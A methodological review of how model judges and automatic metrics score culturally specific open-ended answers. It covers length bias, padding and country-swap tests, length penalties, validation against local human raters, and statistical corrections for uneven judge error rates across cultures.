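*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) makes the strongest case against assuming that graders simply reward length. Six model configurations answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese examinations and then graded all the answers. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher with every judge, with typical correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But one family of models wrote answers 2.3 times longer than the other's, and the two families' average scores were almost equal, at 0.875 and 0.868. Lin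 concludes that longer answers to the same question score higher because they cover more of the rubric.

That explanation is plausible, but the averages could also come out equal if the longer answers had weaker content and the judges gave them extra credit for length. The study can't rule this out because no people graded the answers.

A better test changes length and content separately. Soumik's padded pairs add length while trying to keep the quality constant. In another 25 pairs, one answer was missing part of its content, and each of the five judges preferred the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. Llama 3.3 and the two Gemini models also favoured padding, so a judge that can detect missing content may still reward added length.

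Evaluators can also look for bias in ordinary answers if they know which ones are right. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as a judge's accuracy when the right answer is the longer of two, minus its accuracy when the right answer is the shorter. A judge that is right 85% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second has a bias of 25 points. Judges in the study had a similar problem with pairs in which the more informative answer was wrong. They were more than 65% accurate when 32% of the test pairs were of this kind, but only slightly better than chance when half were. A test in which the fuller answer is usually right can therefore make a judge look much better than it is.

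With ratings from local people, a regression can estimate the effect:

J = a + bH + cL

A judge's preference for length can be estimated by fitting J = a + bH + cL, where J is the judge's score, H is the local raters' score and L is the answer's length. The coefficient c shows how much the judge's score rises with each extra unit of length when the raters' score stays the same. Noisy ratings can make c too large, because length then partly stands in for quality that the ratings missed. *AudioJudge* (2025) applied a simpler version of this idea to spoken answers, using only pairs that people had rated as ties. Every judge preferred the longer answer, but the ranking of systems changed little because ties made up only about 20% of the data.

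Length can also influence human raters. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), another test of spoken answers, the measured preference for length was 17.3% for model judges and 12.9% for people. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found a model grader less sensitive to essay length than human raters were. Asking local raters whether an answer is accurate, separately from how much they like it, should reduce this bias.

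### Four tests for a scorer

An evaluator can test a scorer without access to its internals by giving it answers that deserve little or no credit.

The padding test adds three sentences to each of 100 answers that local raters have marked wrong. The added sentences must be true, but they must not help answer the question or contain anything in the key. If the scorer accepts 12 of the answers before padding and 21 afterwards, padding probably caused nine more false accepts. A model judge may change some verdicts between runs, so it should also grade the unpadded answers twice to show how much change to expect by chance. Padding 100 right answers in the same way will show whether the scorer rejects good answers for being long.

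In the list test, the tester answers each question about a country with the five most common answers to that question in other countries' answer keys. The list contains no knowledge of the country beyond what it shares with others, so its score is the score that guessing can achieve. Submitting one item, then three, then five will show how quickly the score rises with length.

For the generic-answer test, write a careful paragraph for each type of question and submit it unchanged for every country. Its average score, G, is a floor that requires no local knowledge. If scores run from 0 to 1, a model's score S can be rescaled as

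(S − G) / (1 − G)

If the generic paragraph scores 0.30, a model that scores 0.45 is only 21% of the way from that floor to a perfect score. The same test can measure how much stereotyped answers raise scores. Myung and colleagues found that GPT-4 often answered food questions about West Java with "seblak", one of the region's most famous dishes. Submitting a region's best-known dish for every food question would show how many points such answers earn.

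The country-swap test takes a specific answer that is right for one country and replaces that country's name with another's. It then scores the edited answer on the same question about the second country, with that country's key or reference if the scorer uses one. The score should fall sharply. A judge whose average drops only from 4.1 to 3.9 out of 5 is mostly grading something other than local accuracy.

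This test works only if the two countries have different customs. When Myung and colleagues counted shared words in the answer keys, Northern Nigeria had the least in common with Greece, Ethiopia and South Korea. Indonesia and West Java would be a poor pair, as would Spain and Mexico, because their answers overlap heavily. A local rater should check a sample, since some swapped answers will be right by coincidence. A generic paragraph should score about the same before and after the swap, so the test can detect generic answers as well as lenient scorers.

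### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to state a word limit in the question. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues for this because many questions leave the expected length unclear. A limit suits questions about snacks better than questions about funerals, where a model may have to omit the reason for a custom. The same number of words also allows more content in some languages than in others, since Turkish and Korean often put into one word what English expresses in several. Cutting answers off at the limit is fairer than giving zero to every answer that exceeds it, because a zero would penalize models for following instructions poorly, which they already do more often in languages they handle badly.

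Scoring only the first answer removes the benefit of listing many guesses, but it makes the score depend on the order of the answers. It also requires a program or model that can find the first answer after an opening such as "Snacks vary, but", and it gives no credit for the rest of a correct list. When gifts to new parents differ between regions of India, an answer that names the gift for each region is better than one that names a single gift. For questions with several good answers, evaluators can instead score the share of listed items that are correct, so one correct item out of five earns 0.2.

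Negative criteria penalize wrong guesses, but they take more work to write, and they must subtract points for errors rather than give credit for avoiding them. When Mahmoud and colleagues recalculated HealthBench scores with credit for avoided errors, an untrained model's score rose from 21.2% to 47.4%, although its answers were unchanged.

A separate criterion for relevance or specificity keeps good writing from hiding a lack of content. In *NORMCRAFT* (2026), the judge must rate whether the generated knowledge "directly addresses the cultural distinctions needed for the question" and give mostly generic content an overall score of 1 out of 4. *CRISP* (2026) apparently places an answer that is too generic to settle the practical issue in the middle of its five-point scale. Zeng and colleagues usually allow 6 to 8 out of 10 for a vague version of a clear position. The same generic answer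 could therefore get a poor, middling or fairly good score, depending on the prompt. People also find specificity hard to grade. Annotators agreed on it less than on any other dimension that Vo and Koyejo tested.

All three prompts include an instruction to the judge not to reward length. This is easy to add, but an evaluator still needs the padding test to check whether the judge follows it.

Another option is to subtract points for length directly. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula used for HealthBench Professional:

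adjusted score = s − c(ℓ − 2000)

Here s is the original score from 0 to 1, ℓ is the number of characters and c is 0.0000294. An answer of 4,400 characters loses about seven points out of 100. The right value of c depends on the test, and the report uses a value more than twice as large for HealthBench Hard. The formula also adds points to answers under 2,000 characters, and even a blank answer gains nearly six points, so the formula makes little sense for questions that need only a word or a sentence.

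A length penalty can also lead developers to cut useful content or tune their systems to the formula. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system tested on HealthBench Professional. The system's answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest average score, 0.47, because they left out content that the rubrics required. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68. The developers then told the system to aim for that range, and its average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters.

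## Checking a scorer against local raters

Testing a scorer on padded and generic answers can expose its weak points, but it doesn't show how often the scorer misjudges the answers that models normally give. To measure that, an evaluator needs local people to mark a sample of those normal answers. Many published checks are limited. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* counts a study as having a human check if it compared its judge with human labels in at least one language, even if the judge graded answers in many more languages.

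### Collecting the verdicts

The sample should include randomly chosen answers for each pairing of language and model under test. A strong model gives few wrong answers, so Iranmanesh and colleagues' check of GPT-5's Persian answers provides little evidence about false accepts. About 200 answers per culture is a reasonable start. If the scorer agrees with the raters on 90% of them, the margin of error is about four percentage points, compared with eight for 50 answers.

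At least two local raters should mark each answer. With only one, as in Uzor and colleagues' Igbo study, nobody can separate the scorer's mistakes from the rater's habits. The raters must also come from the place in question, not just speak its language. *Samiksha*, a large evaluation of chatbots for India by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, found that models sometimes answered Bengali questions as if the user lived in Bangladesh. One answer about paying electricity bills recommended the Bangladeshi payment services bKash and Nagad, which a rater from Dhaka might well have accepted.

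Raters should work separately and without seeing the scorer's verdict. In *JuICE*, people marked a broader range of implicit and culturally situated errors than model judges did, so raters who start from a judge's verdict may overlook problems they would have noticed on their own. *Tiny Moves* (2026), a study of hypothesis refinement, hid the judge's verdicts from its raters and gave them the exact prompt the judge received, so different instructions couldn't explain a disagreement.

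Raters also need a way to decline. In *Samiksha*, Bhat and colleagues let raters reply that they couldn't judge an answer because nobody in their area would ask the question. An evaluator should treat such replies as missing data. *Samiksha* codes them as −1 on a scale from 1 to 3, and its formula for the overall score averages four ratings. Unless Bhat and colleagues dropped the −1s first, one such reply would lower an otherwise perfect answer from 3 to 2.

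Local raters can't check every claim. In a pilot for *Samiksha*, people without expert training found it hard to judge whether answers were factually correct, so Bhat and colleagues instead asked them whether they would trust the answer. Someone who has attended many local funerals can judge an account of the mourning customs, but a claim about the history of those customs may need a specialist.

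The evaluator first calculates how well the raters agree with each other, because that sets the standard for the scorer. A kappa of 0.5 between scorer and raters is respectable if the raters' own kappa is 0.5, but poor if theirs is 0.85. The evaluator then compares the scorer with the raters separately for each culture, and reports false accepts and false rejects as well as overall agreement.

### A check in three countries

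*CUS-QA* follows most of this procedure. Its questions are about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine, and some come with a picture. Native speakers wrote them from Wikipedia pages, looking for facts that are well known in the country but not outside it. Examples include which Prague metro line is the oldest and what a Ukrainian dish in a photograph is called. The study tested five models on the text questions and five on the image questions, in the local language and in English.

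Two native speakers marked each answer yes or no on four criteria:

- Correctness: the answer is right, given the reference. Minor false details don't matter.
- Truth: everything in the answer is true, whether or not it answers the question.
- Relevance: the answer contains only what the question asks for and is specific enough.
- Coherence: the answer is grammatical and in the right language.

Separate criteria help show what is wrong with an answer. A generic paragraph can meet the criteria for truth and coherence but fail those for correctness and relevance. On Czech text questions asked in Czech, 58.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's answers were correct, but 53.4% met all four criteria.

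The raters' average kappa was 0.84 for correctness, 0.86 for truth, 0.80 for coherence and 0.70 for relevance. Agreement on correctness was lower for the Czech image questions, with a kappa of 0.65 in Czech and 0.58 in English. The raters were all university students, so a more varied group might agree less.

The study then compared automatic scorers with the human verdicts on correctness. chrF, a string metric, counts the short runs of characters that two texts share. The model judge is Llama 3.3 70B, which is given the reference answer.

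| Scorer | Ranking models: text | Ranking models: images | Single answers: text | Single answers: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| BERTScore | 0.82 | −0.27 | – | – |
| Model judge | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

String metrics did well on the text questions because many of the answers are names. Czech and Slovak reference answers average about 20 characters, and the name of the wrong castle or politician usually shares few letters with the right one. chrF also works with the case endings of Slavic languages. For a question about where the carmaker Tatra has its factory, the reference answer is "V Kopřivnici" ("in Kopřivnice"), which shares most of its letters with the town's name. Explanations of a custom would be much harder to score with chrF.

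BERTScore's negative correlation means it tended to rank worse models higher. On the Czech image questions in English, Llama 4 Scout gave the most correct answers (13.3%) but had the lowest BERTScore, while idefics had the highest BERTScore with only 3.1% of its answers correct. When nearly all answers are wrong, the score may mostly reflect their form, since a short wrong name can resemble the reference more closely than a correct answer in a full sentence.

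The ranking correlations are imprecise because they compare only five models. Swapping two adjacent models in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, so the gap between 0.87 and 0.95 is smaller than the effect of one swap. The detailed results for text questions also seem to contain a copying error. They repeat the Czech automatic scores under Ukraine, and the judge's correlation of 0.70 for Ukrainian questions in English matches those copied scores. Elsewhere the paper gives different judge scores for Ukraine, which rank the models in the same order as the human verdicts. The judge's average of 0.95 should therefore probably be 1.00. Leaving Ukraine out barely changes the string and embedding results, giving 0.88 for chrF and 0.80 for BERTScore.

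Correlations for single answers are lower because errors don't average out. Suppose a scorer gets a random 20% of its verdicts wrong. Models that are right 30%, 40% and 50% of the time would score 38%, 44% and 50%, so the scorer would rank them correctly despite its errors. Anyone who uses a scorer to pick out bad answers, or to train a model, needs the single-answer correlations.

Those figures also vary by language. ROUGE-L's correlation on single text answers was 0.66 in Czech but 0.15 in Ukrainian, probably because a widely used ROUGE program ignores Cyrillic letters. The judge's correlation was 0.87 to 0.89 in the three local languages but 0.67 to 0.71 in English. Local names often have several English versions, which may make them harder to compare.

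### When people and judges rank models differently

The results from *Samiksha* are much less encouraging. Native speakers of 11 languages, including Indian English, wrote 23,785 questions about health, law, finance and education. Bhat and colleagues collected about 150,000 assessments from people and 1.6 million from model judges, according to the abstract (the main text gives 1.3 million for the judges). People and model judges had no answer key and used the same rubric, which covers content, language, trustworthiness and local knowledge.

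The human and judge rankings of the models had a Kendall's tau of 0.27. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that are in opposite orders. A value of 0.27 means that about 64% of pairs were in the same order, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The model judges ranked GPT-5 first, but it came last of 14 models when people marked single answers. Bhat and colleagues suspect that the judges favour something in GPT-5's style. When they read the answers more closely, they found that GPT-5's were long, full of jargon and poorly adapted to India.

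But the human ratings also conflict with each other. When raters saw two answers side by side and chose the better one, GPT-5 finished near the top. Some of the apparent disagreement between people and judges therefore comes from how people were asked. GPT-5's last place on the scale from 1 to 3 also reflects a small gap, because all 14 models were within 0.25 points of each other. In the side-by-side comparisons, raters called both answers bad 23.8% of the time and both good only 0.6% of the time, even though single answers averaged 2.57 out of 3. An evaluator has to decide which kind of human rating matters before checking whether a judge reproduces it.

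Showing a judge examples of human marking can bring its marks closer to those of human raters. Bhat and colleagues gave two of the judges examples in the same language and subject, using only answers on which both raters had fully agreed. When Sarvam-M, an Indian model, was the judge, Kendall's tau rose by 80%, and GPT-5 dropped from first to sixth in its ranking. An evaluator who tries this should keep the examples out of the sample used to measure agreement.

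### Choosing between judges

A labelled sample can also help an evaluator choose a judge. Wan, Chen and Chang (2025), in *InsideOut*, asked models to play a reporter interviewing local people in ten cultures. The judge had to decide whether the reporter's language was that of an outsider. Two people marked 100 of the scripts, with a kappa of 0.60, and the researchers compared seven candidate judges with them:

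| Judge | Fleiss' kappa with the two raters |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.16 |

Several of these judges would have been almost useless, and GPT-5 mini did worse than the older o4-mini, so a newer model isn't necessarily a better judge. The winning figure slightly overstates the judge's agreement with people, because Fleiss' kappa covers all three raters and so includes the two people's agreement with each other. The judge's agreement with either person was probably nearer 0.50. Part of its lead over the other six candidates may also be luck, and measuring how much would take a fresh sample.

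The sample has only ten scripts per culture, too few to check the judge's accuracy on any one of them. The two raters were student volunteers who knew cultural studies research, but the paper doesn't describe them as coming from the ten cultures. Both limits matter because the main results compare cultures. Among GPT-4o's scripts, the judge found an outsider's perspective in 6.5% of those set in the United States, 46.9% in Pakistan, 61.5% in Russia and 72.5% in Papua New Guinea. Modest errors that varied by culture could produce the gap between Pakistan and Russia, but not the much larger one between the United States and Papua New Guinea.

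### Correcting uneven errors

Judges seem to make more errors in some languages than in others. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) used judges to decide whether a model had complied with a request for misinformation. The judges' agreement with people typically exceeded 85% but was notably lower for Igbo. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), judge and human labels differed by more than 5% in six of ten languages.

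The direction of the error also varies. Uzor and colleagues' judge gave far higher scores than their Igbo linguist did. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), which covers ten African languages, native speakers usually gave higher scores than GPT-5.2 did, and the gap was larger in Yoruba and Zulu than in some other languages. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every score therefore won't correct the error.

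Even within one language, a model judge can agree with native speakers more on some qualities than on others. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared model judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The correlation was 0.46 for grammar but only 0.16 for language correctness, and the weaker correlation could be due to chance.

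If a judge's error rates differ between cultures, its scores can distort a comparison between them. In an invented example, a model answers 80% of questions about culture A correctly and 40% of those about culture B. The judge accepts 95% of right answers for both cultures, but it also accepts 10% of wrong answers about A and 40% of wrong answers about B, perhaps because its training data included less about B. The model therefore scores 78% on A and 62% on B, which shrinks the gap from 40 percentage points to 16.

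| | Culture A | Culture B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted | 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% | 0.40 × 0.95 = 38% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% | 0.60 × 0.40 = 24% |
| Reported score | 78% | 62% |

A 40-point gap now appears to be 16 points. The judge's ratings match people's on 94% of the answers about A but 74% of those about B, and reporting only the overall agreement of 84% would hide this difference.

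If the evaluator knows the error rates, rearranging the earlier formula for a reported score gives the true accuracy:

T = (S − f) / (1 − r − f)

Here S is the reported score, r is the share of right answers that the judge rejects and f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The evaluator estimates r and f from the answers that local raters have marked. For culture B, T = (0.62 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.40) = 0.40. For culture A, T = (0.78 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.10) = 0.80. Rogan and Gladen published the formula for medical screening in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. The formula also works for string matchers and embedding scorers if they give a yes-or-no verdict.

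Each culture needs its own error rates. If the evaluator used culture A's rates for both, the corrected score for B would be 61%, almost as wrong as before. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied the same mistake in comparisons of two models. On one set of biology questions, using shared error rates gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Wrong answers from weaker models may also be a poor basis for estimating f for a model that makes few mistakes, because the judge may catch them more easily.

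Correcting a score makes it less precise, especially when the judge is poor. Suppose that, for each culture, the judge grades 1,000 answers and local raters mark another 200 chosen at random. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the corrected score a margin of error of about 5 points for A and 12 for B. Grading more answers automatically would help only a little, because the uncertainty in the judge's error rates would remain, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out. Even with unlimited automatic grading, B's margin would be about 10 points.

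The evaluator could instead ignore the judge and report only the raters' marks on those 200 answers. The margins would be about 6 points for A and 7 for B, so the judge makes the estimate for B worse. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where none of seven judges was accurate enough to improve on human marks alone. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough to do so.

A method called PPI++ combines the two sources more cautiously. It starts from the human marks and uses the judge only to adjust them:

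T = H + λ(S − S′)

H is the share of the sample that people accept, S′ is the share of the same sample that the judge accepts, and S is the judge's acceptance rate on the remaining answers. The weight λ is small when the judge is uninformative. If people accept 42% of the sample, the judge accepts 64% of it and 62% of the rest, and λ is 0.5, the estimate is 42% + 0.5 × (62% − 64%) = 41%. In Fiedler's simulations, this method held up better than the Rogan–Gladen formula as the judge got worse.

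### When local raters disagree

These corrections treat the human verdict as the truth, which is awkward when two local raters disagree. The rule for combining their verdicts can change the result considerably. Suppose each rater accepts 60% of the answers and they agree on 90% of them. The share counted as right is 55% if both raters must accept an answer and 65% if one is enough. *CUS-QA* uses the stricter rule.

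Some disagreements come from the instructions. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that an answer can have several correct ratings, depending on how a rater reads the task. The list of five snacks is one such case, and clearer instructions can settle it. Other disagreements are slips rather than differences in local custom. The evaluator can estimate how common slips are by giving each rater some of the same answers again a few weeks later and counting the verdicts that change without a reason.

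A majority vote among three or more raters suits questions with a settled answer, such as which metro line is the oldest, but works badly when answers differ between communities. Madhusudan and colleagues found that bangles were the usual gift to new parents in South India but not in the country's other regions. A national panel would probably vote that answer down, although it is right for millions of people. In such cases, the evaluator should name the region in the question or report results separately by region.

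Where people in the same community differ, the evaluator can use the share of raters who accept each answer as its score. If six of ten accept an answer, it scores 0.6, whereas a majority vote would give it 1. The share also gives a fairer idea of how well a judge could do. No single verdict on that answer can match more than 60% of the raters, and two raters chosen at random would agree only about half the time.

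Replacing the spread of views with one label can also make a model judge look better than people. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, examined this with ratings of code and of programmers' notes about it. On one set of notes, six raters differed by at least two points on a five-point scale for 45% to 50% of the items. Researchers usually compare the judge with the median rating but compare people with one another, which favours the judge because a median is steadier than any one person's rating.

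He and colleagues therefore held out each rater in turn and compared that person's ratings with the median of the others'. By this standard, the best judge from each of the three original studies did worse than a human rater overall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better.

The judges still seemed to beat people on some of the most disputed items, but choosing items because the raters disagree guarantees that those raters look inconsistent. On disputed summaries of code, a person put in the judge's place showed the same apparent advantage. He et al. recommend at least four raters for the held-out comparison. Two local raters are enough to measure agreement but too few to support a claim that a judge is as good as a local person.

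The score can still be corrected when raters disagree. Lee and colleagues assume that the raters have already settled their differences, but the same formula works if every answer has the same number of raters and each rater's verdict counts separately. Then r is the share of favourable human verdicts that the judge contradicts, and f is the share of unfavourable human verdicts that it contradicts. The corrected score estimates how often a local person would accept the model's answer. The margin of error must allow for several verdicts on the same answer, since ten verdicts on one answer provide less information than one verdict on each of ten answers.
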